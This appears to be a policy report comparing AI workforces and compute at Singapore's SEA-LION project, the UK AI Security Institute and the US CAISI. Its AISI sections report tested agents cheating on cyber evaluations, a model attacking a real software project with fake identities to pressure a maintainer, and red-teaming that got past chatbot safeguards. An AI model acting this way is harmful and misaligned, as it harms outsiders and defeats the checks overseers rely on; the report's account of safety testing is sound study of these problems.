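The largest version 3 model has the same number of parameters as the large Apertus model. AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B* reports that the model took 64 H200 chips for 200 hours and then 128 H100 chips for 495 hours, or about 76,000 chip-hours in total. Apertus took about 6 million, roughly 80 times as many.

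| Model | Starting point | Tokens in this training | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v1, 7B | None | 980 billion | 256 A100 | 135,000 |
| SEA-LION v3, 9B | Google's Gemma 2 | 200 billion | 64 H100 | 15,000 |
| SEA-LION v3, 70B | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 200 billion | 64 H200, then 128 H100 | 76,000 |
| Apertus, 70B | None | 15 trillion | Up to 4,096 GH200 | 6,000,000 |

The ratio is approximate because Apertus ran on GH200s, while most of the work on SEA-LION ran on H100s. Both chips belong to the same generation of Nvidia hardware, so the difference between them cannot explain much of the eightyfold gap.

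The gap in computing comes almost entirely from the amount of text. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many as SEA-LION's 200 billion, so the two projects used about the same computing per token. Meta had already done most of the work for SEA-LION, using about 6.4 million chip-hours to train a Llama 3 model of this size, according to Lu and colleagues. AI Singapore added little more than 1 per cent to that. At the rate used above, $2 per chip-hour, its run would have cost about $150,000, compared with $12 million for Apertus, excluding experiments and salaries.

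Published chip-hour totals for adapted models may cover only one stage of training. Lu and colleagues list 1,350 chip-hours for the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION, but Ng and colleagues give that figure for post-training alone. The 76,000 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model exclude fine-tuning, which took about 3,200 more, according to AI Singapore's *Llama3.1 70B CPT SEA-LIONv3 Instruct*.

A smaller run also needs less large-scale model engineering. At the failure rate Meta recorded when training Llama 3, a job on 128 chips would stop about once every 16 days, while one on 4,096 chips would stop about twice a day. Many of the faults that took up the Swiss engineers' time would rarely appear. The team still has to split a 70-billion-parameter model across many chips, but it can do so with existing software on rented servers that somebody else maintains.

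### Smaller again, with help from suppliers

Version 4, from late 2025, went down to 27 billion parameters. Users had told the team they preferred smaller models because large ones cost too much to run in much of Southeast Asia. AI Singapore had also concluded that it did not need to compete with frontier models while companies kept releasing better open models.

The change saved users more money than it saved the team. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing regional model, reports that the version built on Google's Gemma 3 was trained on about 500 billion further tokens, and a sister model on about 100 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 27-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about as much computing as training a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 billion. But the finished Gemma version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

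Google did much of the systems work. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, its engineers helped tune the training software for Gemma 3 and made each training step almost twice as fast. AI Singapore's staff concentrated on the training data. They tested ideas on versions with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, graded documents by quality and gave more weight to the better ones. Gemma had apparently already been trained on the best public Indonesian text, so adding new material helped more than repeating that text.

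Alibaba had a similar role in another version 4 model, which was built on its Qwen3-32B. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud provided technical support while AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the model.

AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* explains that, for version 4.5, the team skipped continued pretraining and only post-trained a Qwen model. In September 2026, the team returned to continued pretraining and larger sizes. AI Singapore's technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), describes two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. They use only 3 billion and 12 billion parameters respectively for each token, but a server must still hold the whole model in memory. Continued pretraining on 32 H200 chips used about 3,700 chip-hours for the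 small model and 6,000 for the large one.

The large model's score on AI Singapore's benchmark rose from 49 to 63 out of 100. Its Burmese score rose from 5 to 31 and its Tamil score from 22 to 56. The small model gained only about 5 points despite receiving more than four times as much new text, so the extra data did not make up for its smaller size.

### Linguists, interviews and tests

A team adapting a model runs out of good text long before it runs out of chips. Weak coverage of Khmer, Lao and Burmese was a main reason for the project, but together they made up 3 per cent of the new training data for the 70-billion-parameter model of SEA-LION version 3, compared with 13 per cent for Chinese.

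Some of the material the team wanted was not online. Lu and colleagues mention farming in rural areas and the experiences of migrant workers, which the team had to document through field interviews. Synthetic text (text written by another model) was quicker to produce, but people had to check it by hand. Copyright holders also raised their prices after well-known lawsuits against AI companies. This work requires data engineers, people who can negotiate licences, and linguists and native speakers (whose knowledge is a niche specialism), but not experience with large training runs.

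Native speakers are just as important in testing. When the project began, there were no high-quality tests for Lao or Khmer, or for longer conversations in Malay and Tagalog. AI Singapore therefore built SEA-HELM, a benchmark that now covers seven regional languages. Wherever possible, its questions are original texts by native speakers, because translated questions often sound unnatural and assume a foreign culture. In one part, the model has to suggest culturally appropriate responses to everyday situations that Filipino speakers helped write. In another, linguists test whether a model can produce sentences that use a particular grammatical feature. The team runs each test eight times and calculates a margin of error, because a model's answers vary between runs.

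SEA-HELM has two weaknesses as evidence of success. The organisation that trains the models also designs the test, so it could easily favour the abilities it has worked on, even unintentionally. SEA-HELM also still has no scores for Khmer or Lao, two of the languages that most needed help, so the public results provide little evidence about either. Google DeepMind does describe a synthetic Khmer test set that the team used to track progress during training.

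The work still requires systems engineering. During post-training for version 4.8, the model generated answers in up to 3,000 simultaneous agent sessions, a much larger Nvidia model scored them token by token, and the trainer updated the model while new sessions ran. Building such a system takes experienced software and machine-learning engineers. The difficulties differ from those of keeping 4,096 chips synchronised for months, and engineers can apply more of the skills they learned on other large software systems.

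AI Singapore has also kept many of its people. Of the 29 team members named for the 70-billion-parameter model, 20 are also among the 41 contributors to version 4.8. This is encouraging for a public team, given how quickly companies lose researchers, and it means that the team could draw on its earlier experience when building later versions.

### Buying, building and the options between

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, published in February 2026, Lu and colleagues divide a government's options into buying, building and hybrids, and describe what each requires. The skill columns below are inferred from those descriptions.

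| Option | Large-scale model engineering | Transferable technical expertise | Niche specialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy:** pay for each use through a company's interface | None | Main need: software, security | Knowledge of the service's field |
| **Buy:** license a dedicated copy on an approved cloud | None | Main need, with more cloud and security work | Knowledge of the service's field |
| **Hybrid:** let a bought model search private government files | None | Main need: databases, search, access control | Knowledge of the files, such as law or benefits |
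| **Hybrid:** license a company's base model and fine-tune it | A little, for post-training | Main need: data and machine learning | Experts to write and check examples |
| **Hybrid:** joint venture or national cloud with a company | Mostly the partner's, with enough in government to judge its work | Security, infrastructure, contract oversight | Depends on the use |
| **Build:** adapt an open-weight model | Some, rising with size | Main need: data, post-training, evaluation | Essential for language and culture |
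| **Build:** train from scratch | Essential | Essential | Some, such as linguistics |

Only the last row requires a team like the Swiss one. In most of the others, the scarce people are good general engineers, including those who build tools on bought models, and experts in the subjects the model has to cover. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency for adult training, uses a model connected to a private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. The agency controls the data even though it did not train the model.

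The line between building a model and the hybrid strategies is unclear. Lu and colleagues classify adapting an open model as building, because the government controls the resulting weights, but later call versions 2 and 3 of SEA-LION a hybrid strategy. The label is a poor guide to staffing, because a ministry that announces it will "build" a model might need either a few dozen people and 128 rented chips or a supercomputer and a team that can run it for months.

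Lu and colleagues warn that a model nobody chooses to use is a poor investment, however well it works, and that local projects can fail for lack of data and skill. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

### Still dependent on others

A country that adapts a foreign model still relies on whoever trained it. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so the country cannot fully check what went into them. Some of the original developer's choices are also hard to undo. The SEA-LION team could choose the tokenizer for the small model it trained itself in 2023, but SEA-LION v4.8 keeps Nvidia's, which uses about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Replacing it would mean changing parts of the pretrained model, so the team left that for later.

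Lu and colleagues reply that no sensible national strategy depends on a single model. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its agencies to use the national model. A government can buy commercial models for ordinary tasks and keep a model it controls for sensitive ones. It should also spread its risks across several suppliers. Adapted weights stay on the government's servers, so a company cannot switch them off as it could an online service.

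Singapore has followed this advice. Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships for AI products, told Thian in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that SEA-LION has versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. Nvidia's Nemotron has since become the fifth base. AI Singapore therefore did not simply exchange Meta for Alibaba, though TechNode's headline describes a switch from one to the other. The team can take its regional data and benchmark from one base to the next, which makes changing supplier fairly easy.

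This protects Singapore well if one company changes its terms or stops releasing models, but less well if they all do. Singapore would then have to rely on ageing models or return to pretraining, where its published experience with SEA-LION goes no further than 7 billion parameters, in 2023. By Lu and colleagues' own argument about capability debt, that experience loses value if nobody uses it, and having Google's engineers tune the training software does little to renew it.

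AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection includes a version of Switzerland's 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. Singapore still depends on Switzerland for the original model, but can inspect how the Swiss developers made it.

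## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring researchers to test frontier models

While Switzerland and Singapore hired people to make models, the British government built a team to test models made by companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff look for dangerous abilities in new models, often before release, and report their findings to ministers, security agencies and the developers. The whole department employed one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, and AISI now has more than 100 technical staff.

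### Counting years of experience

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces AISI back to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. It soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. According to the taskforce's first progress report (2023), DSIT had only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join and had three years' experience in the field.

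Hogarth tracked recruitment by adding up the researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total reached 50 after 11 weeks. It was 150 by the end of October 2023, according to his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

This total is hard to interpret. It rises by ten whether the team hires one person with ten years' experience or five people with two years each, and a year of experience counts the same whether it comes from an AI governance specialist or an engineer who has run large training jobs. The reports gave no headcount and no breakdown by skill.

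Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became the Taskforce's research director and kept his university post. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on governance and safety protocols, and Rumman Chowdhury had led a large public red-teaming event. Other recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research. Most of these people knew how to study models, and the Taskforce did not advertise anyone's experience of running large training jobs.

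It relied on partners for narrower subjects and had 11 of them by October, including Gryphon Scientific for biosecurity, the security firm Trail of Bits, and ARC Evals, which later became METR. These partnerships quickly provided niche specialists whom a new team could not have kept busy full-time.

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and from then on it mostly reported how many researchers it had instead of their years of experience. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number of technical researchers at over 30 in May 2024. By then its research leaders included Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. AISI has since more than tripled its technical staff, and its funding is £66 million (about $88 million) a year. This is well above the estimated computing cost of developing Apertus, though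 it also covers salaries and grants. CAISI, the American equivalent, has about $10 million this year.

### Why people came

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second report, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." AISI still pays far more than most of the civil service. Most technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level in September 2026, the base was £74,605 and the allowance £70,395. The employer's generous pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base. AISI's advertisement *Strategy Lead AI Security Institute* offered £54,415 for a non-technical post that requires deep knowledge of Whitehall.

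The top technical rate is about one-sixteenth of what OpenAI's UK arm spent per employee in 2025. Even without shares, OpenAI's salaries averaged about £790,000. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that many AISI researchers gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty".

AISI could offer such people several things that most ministries cannot. They would work under well-known researchers and have priority use of public supercomputers in which the government has invested more than £1.5 billion, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. They would also see unreleased models from several competing companies, whereas a company's researchers normally see only its own.

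Political backing also mattered. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the DSIT secretary, and the Taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street. Leung, now AISI's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. Ilott's successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen ties with the intelligence services.

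AISI also had to hire quickly, because AI companies often take about a week from application to first day. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes "Class Approvals", which it began piloting in 2024. These let AISI appoint people to certain types of role without a full competition, provided that it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported what it had done. The Commission later enlarged AISI's allowance and extended the method to other organisations.

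Some of these appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a 24-month appointment.

AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. Its security engineers are an exception, because they need a clearance that normally requires five years' residence in the UK.

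### What the job advertisements ask for

AISI's job advertisements are better evidence of its skill mix than its leaders' CVs, because managers write advertisements to fill particular gaps. The table covers four technical jobs from three advertisements published in 2026. The first two come from *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team that studies whether models can detect tests or hide their reasoning. The third comes from *Misuse Red Team*, for a team that attacks models' safeguards, and the fourth from *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. The sorting into kinds of skill is an interpretation.

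| Job | Transferable technical expertise | Niche specialism | Experience of training large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model transparency, research scientist | Required: research with language models, code for experiments | Useful: interpretability, alignment | Absent, though fine-tuning counts as relevant research |
| Model transparency, research engineer | Required: production-quality Python, research infrastructure, some work with language models at scale | Useful: interpretability tools | Preferred: work with models of about 100 billion parameters or more, such as post-training |
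| Safeguards, scientist or engineer | Main need: research with language models, publications, machine-learning code | Useful: attacks on AI systems, alignment | Optional: training is one of four examples of suitable research |
| Security engineer | Main need: strong software engineering, cloud systems | Useful: deeper security knowledge, AI risks | Absent |

None of the four jobs requires experience training large models. One prefers it, one accepts it as one of several alternatives, and two do not mention it. For the job that prefers it, AISI calls work with very large models a "useful signal" that it does not expect every candidate to have. The work it lists is post-training, fine-tuning and interpretability, not pretraining.

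The security job relies most on transferable expertise. Applicants do not have to be career security specialists. AISI wants a good engineer who thinks like an attacker and will learn the rest on the job. Both transparency jobs require applicants to get AI agents to do useful work and check the results, a skill that hardly existed when the Taskforce began.

Advertisements are limited evidence because they set out what a candidate must have, and successful applicants may have much more. The teams include former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, some of whom may well have worked on large training runs. These advertisements also understate AISI's need for biologists and chemists, whom it employs or consults for other tests. Still, AISI evidently does not need large-scale model engineers in most teams, since it has enough money to ask for them if it did.

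Xander Davies, the red team's 25-year-old leader, came to AISI after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It uses its own software to send a model thousands of automated prompts. This work takes research skill and persistence, but it doesn't require experience running thousands of chips.

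### One evaluation, from access to report

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in important software. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. Its work on this and other models shows how the different skills are used together.

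AISI concentrates on models that are likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. To get access, it has to agree with the developer which version it will test, when, and with which safeguards switched off. This is mainly a job for policy and legal staff, but they need help from a researcher who knows which settings would make the results meaningless.

Cyber specialists then decide what a worrying result would look like. To test long attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to get from a starting point to a protected target. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Designing it requires niche specialists who know how real intruders proceed and which steps are hard.

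Tests in chemistry and biology need different specialists, partly because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. AISI gave its questions to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, who scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology.

**Building the test** takes transferable expertise. Software engineers set up the simulated network and connect the model to it. AISI's Inspect, a free software library that other governments and companies also use, runs tests and handles the tools a model may call. Security engineers put each agent inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, to separate it from AISI's other systems.

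**Elicitation.** A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers write a program that gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and repeats the cycle, perhaps thousands of times. They try different instructions and tools, and different ways of shortening the record of earlier steps when it becomes too long for the model to process. AISI also asks developers to turn off filters that would block dangerous requests, because it wants to know everything the model can do, including what the filters would normally block.

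Test results also depend on the agent's computing budget. AISI found that raising the usual limit changed agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A team that stops a test too early can therefore declare a dangerous model safe. Elicitation mostly needs patient machine-learning engineers with good experimental habits. AISI had some early on, and in May 2024 its agents placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of general AI assistants.

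As with Singapore's SEA-HELM, a single run is not enough. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes May results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the standard 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, at about 31 to 83 per cent for the first range and 11 to 60 per cent for the second. The tests show that the model can complete both attacks, but they give only a rough estimate of how reliably it does so.

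AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so when an agent succeeds, somebody has to check whether it solved the problem or found a way round it. Software can scan the transcripts first, and then cyber specialists read the suspicious ones. When another model does the grading, statisticians also have to measure how reliable its grades are.

The last step is reporting, which requires people who can explain a technical result to a minister without overstating its certainty. AISI published its first findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic's announcement. It also gives companies details of weaknesses in their safeguards so they can fix them and ask for another test. Security agencies may receive material that the public does not.

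Nobody in this sequence has to train a frontier model. Someone who has trained one could help judge a developer's claims, but one or two such people could advise several teams.

### Measuring the gap to open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI used the same skills to study how soon dangerous cyber abilities reach open-weight models. It tested leading open and closed models and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well as each open one. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two of the open models, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

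If these figures are right, a government that sees an alarming result in a closed model has perhaps half a year to prepare before the ability becomes freely available. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the gap could differ in biology. It also depends on how well testers draw out the abilities of both closed and open models, because a poorly prompted open model would seem further behind than it is.

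### When a tested model attacked a real project

Testers who give a capable agent tools and remove its safeguards also create a security problem for themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of an old cyber range with a new one in late July, in which AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people or organisations.

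Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five of its 43 runs, but the runs were not fully independent because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

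The agents did not break out of their virtual machines. AISI had given them internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the intended route to solving the task as unworkable. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

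AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test system. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

Good secure-systems engineers could have prevented much of this. They could have limited agents' internet access to a short list of download sites, recorded every outside connection, and written software to stop a run when an agent did something unexpected. A cyber specialist or an expert in language models can design an excellent attack simulation without thinking about these safeguards. AISI already knew it needed more such engineers. Its security job advertisement, which closed nine days before the discovery, listed detection tools for model evaluations among the things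 the recruit might build.

The repairs took two months. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it also scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour. Several teams then rebuilt the testing environment with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), they tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how they design tests. AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October.

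Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which an outside evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Several organisations were slow to notice that testing practices adequate for weaker models had become dangerous, so carelessness at AISI is a poor explanation.

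Security engineers could fix the security hole, but explaining the model's behaviour required a different specialism. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, rebuilt the situation as a simulation and studied the model's actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

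### Access by permission

AISI's skills are of limited use if a company decides not to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to compel access and that Parliament would have to legislate to give it one. For now, AISI relies on companies to grant access voluntarily.

That goodwill failed in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The reason had little to do with AISI's work. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*,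 notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access had lapsed for 17 days. Even a gap that short could easily cover the whole period between a model's completion and its release.

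AISI usually answers doubts about voluntary access by saying that companies benefit from the testing. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that developers keep coming back because the tests are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models, and its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had found dozens of vulnerabilities. This explains well why a company would want AISI's help, but it does not secure access when the company has a stronger reason to refuse or a foreign government asks it to.

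AISI has not asked for stronger powers either. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published the day after the Telegraph story, says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute expertise to shared standards. There is a case for this, since developers' researchers may speak more freely to a scientific partner than to an inspector. But a partner has to accept whatever developers choose to give it. Better recruitment cannot solve that, though AISI can test open-weight models without permission.

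How much AISI learns about training is unclear. The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. AISI says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", and the transparency advertisement mentions access to reasoning records from several laboratories' models. Both accounts could be partly true if companies share selected details. Either way, a specialist in large training runs would have much less to do at AISI than at a regulator that could demand a company's training records.

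### Turnover and independence

A "tour of duty" is temporary, and by November 2026 AISI's careers page listed both Irving and Gal as former leaders. Beaumont was still interim director in May, and in June AISI advertised for a chief research officer and for a director on £100,000 to £162,500. Since becoming the prime minister's adviser, Leung has divided her time between that role and AISI.

Some turnover is useful, because new arrivals bring recent knowledge from companies whose methods change every few months. It is more damaging when the person who leaves is the only one who understands a test or has the trust of a developer's safety team. AISI has put many of its methods into shared software, which reduces the risk of losing knowledge of a test, but it cannot preserve personal trust in the same way.

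The movement of staff between the institute and AI companies also raises a question about independence. An official who came from OpenAI, or hopes to work there next, may be reluctant to embarrass it. The institute also has a reason to be lenient, since a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next test. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that critics thought the first safety institutes' close and productive ties to industry might affect their impartiality.

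The Taskforce answered this early on by arguing that companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". It also said that its appointees would follow DSIT's rules on conflicts of interest while in post and the standard rules on outside jobs when they left. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. He gave up a large gain by doing so, as the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion.

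AISI's publications are stronger evidence of its independence than its rules are. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. An institute that was protecting its staff's former employers or its access to models would be unlikely to have published that. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot check whether it is as frank about its other findings.

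## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a small expert team

The United States set up a testing institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, but has given it far less money than Britain has given its institute. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its staff test American and foreign models and write voluntary guidelines for companies. In 2026 the centre lost two leaders in about three months, stopped publishing most of its model evaluations and came under closer White House control.

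### From safety institute to industry contact

Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and observers expected the centre to turn from safety to promoting the industry. The centre still kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

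The centre's duties also changed when it was renamed in 2025. According to SSTI, a science-policy non-profit, the Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, and told it to write security guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added seventeen tasks, from measurement science to the analysis of foreign competitors. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Three concern competition with China or the spread of American AI at home and abroad, and the other two concern secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

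By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it test their models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, as they do for AISI. Companies take part voluntarily, so CAISI, like AISI, cannot require them to provide a model.

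### Six teams

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, describes six small teams. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation of the skills the teams' work requires.

| Team | Main work | Transferable technical expertise | Niche specialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents or poison their data | Main need: software, security | Attacks on AI models |
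| Applied Systems | Measuring how AI performs in real workplaces | Main need: statistics, experimental design | Knowledge of the work under study |
| Chem/Bio | Testing chemical and biological abilities | Test software, statistics | Essential: biosecurity, structural and computational biology |
| Cyber | Testing whether models can find and exploit software flaws | Test software, security | Essential: vulnerability research |
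| Frontier Assessment | Comparing American and foreign models, and testing before release | Main need: large-scale test software, elicitation | Some, for judging effects on national security |
| Partnerships | Writing guidelines and managing agreements with companies | Broad technical knowledge, alongside policy skills | Some, such as international standards |

None of the six descriptions mentions experience training large models. Someone with that experience would be most useful to Frontier Assessment, which also studies how models' abilities may develop. But most of that team's work is building test software, measuring partial progress on hard tasks and comparing what different models cost to use.

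NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a call for experts from December 2025, puts more emphasis on measurement than AISI's job advertisements do. CAISI asked for engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biology specialists, and people experienced in validating measurements. Its example projects included checking whether a model can reliably grade another model's answers and whether popular benchmarks are statistically valid. A statistician who has validated medical or school tests would already know many of these problems.

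The same is true of uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Their basic design is close to that of a clinical trial. NIST's draft guidance for these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027.

Writing standards takes a different mix of skills. Jobright's *AI Standards Architect*, a job listing for the centre, describes a computer scientist who researches and drafts guidelines, manages the documents as they develop and coordinates with technical working groups. This role requires broad technical knowledge and patience for committee work more than deep knowledge of one field.

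For some niche subjects, CAISI uses outside expertise. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of models' risks in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

The centre hires only US citizens, while AISI can appoint people of almost any nationality to most technical jobs. Non-citizens earn more than half of the AI-relevant doctorates in the US, so this is a serious restriction. At the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring, although nine months earlier the centre had been looking for staff, guest researchers and non-profit partners. NIST gives no reason for this, but a shortage of money is a plausible one.

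### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan, according to a May 2026 costing by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million for 2026.

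Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the $15 million figure and says that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The funding ratio is consistent with AISI's £66 million, or about $88 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, counts only the $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. If that budget is $88 million, the fraction is closer to one-ninth.

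The lower figure probably better reflects the centre's position at the end of 2026, because the loan period has ended. The loan provided a third of the money available in 2026, so a hiring freeze would be unsurprising if nothing has replaced it.

The gap looks even larger as a share of each government's budget. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share that Britain spends on AISI. This comparison is a better guide to the two governments' priorities than to how much funding they need, because the cost of a test doesn't rise in proportion to the size of the government running it.

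### What a full team would cost

IFP estimated annual costs for two versions of the centre. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million, could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but would leave many of its secondary tasks undone. An "equipped" CAISI, at $84 million, could carry out everything in the Action Plan, including frequent testing, work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and a large role in international standards.

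IFP's written estimate doesn't give a total headcount for the larger version, but its assumptions can be used to estimate one. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's other internal costs, which brings the cost of each post to about $350,000. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then 10 per cent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 per cent of that same total for computing.

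Dividing $84 million by 1.18 gives about $71 million, and dividing again by 1.1 leaves about $65 million for staff. At $350,000 each, that pays for roughly 185 posts. This number is an inference from IFP's percentages, and IFP's text does not state it, so anyone planning a budget should check it against the spreadsheet IFP published with the estimate.

IFP's subtotals suggest that 185 may be slightly high. Its four main areas of work cost $52 million before the additions, enough for about 149 posts. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones, which would bring the total to between 163 and 173. The remaining money could cover other expenses, or IFP may have budgeted for more support posts than that ratio implies.

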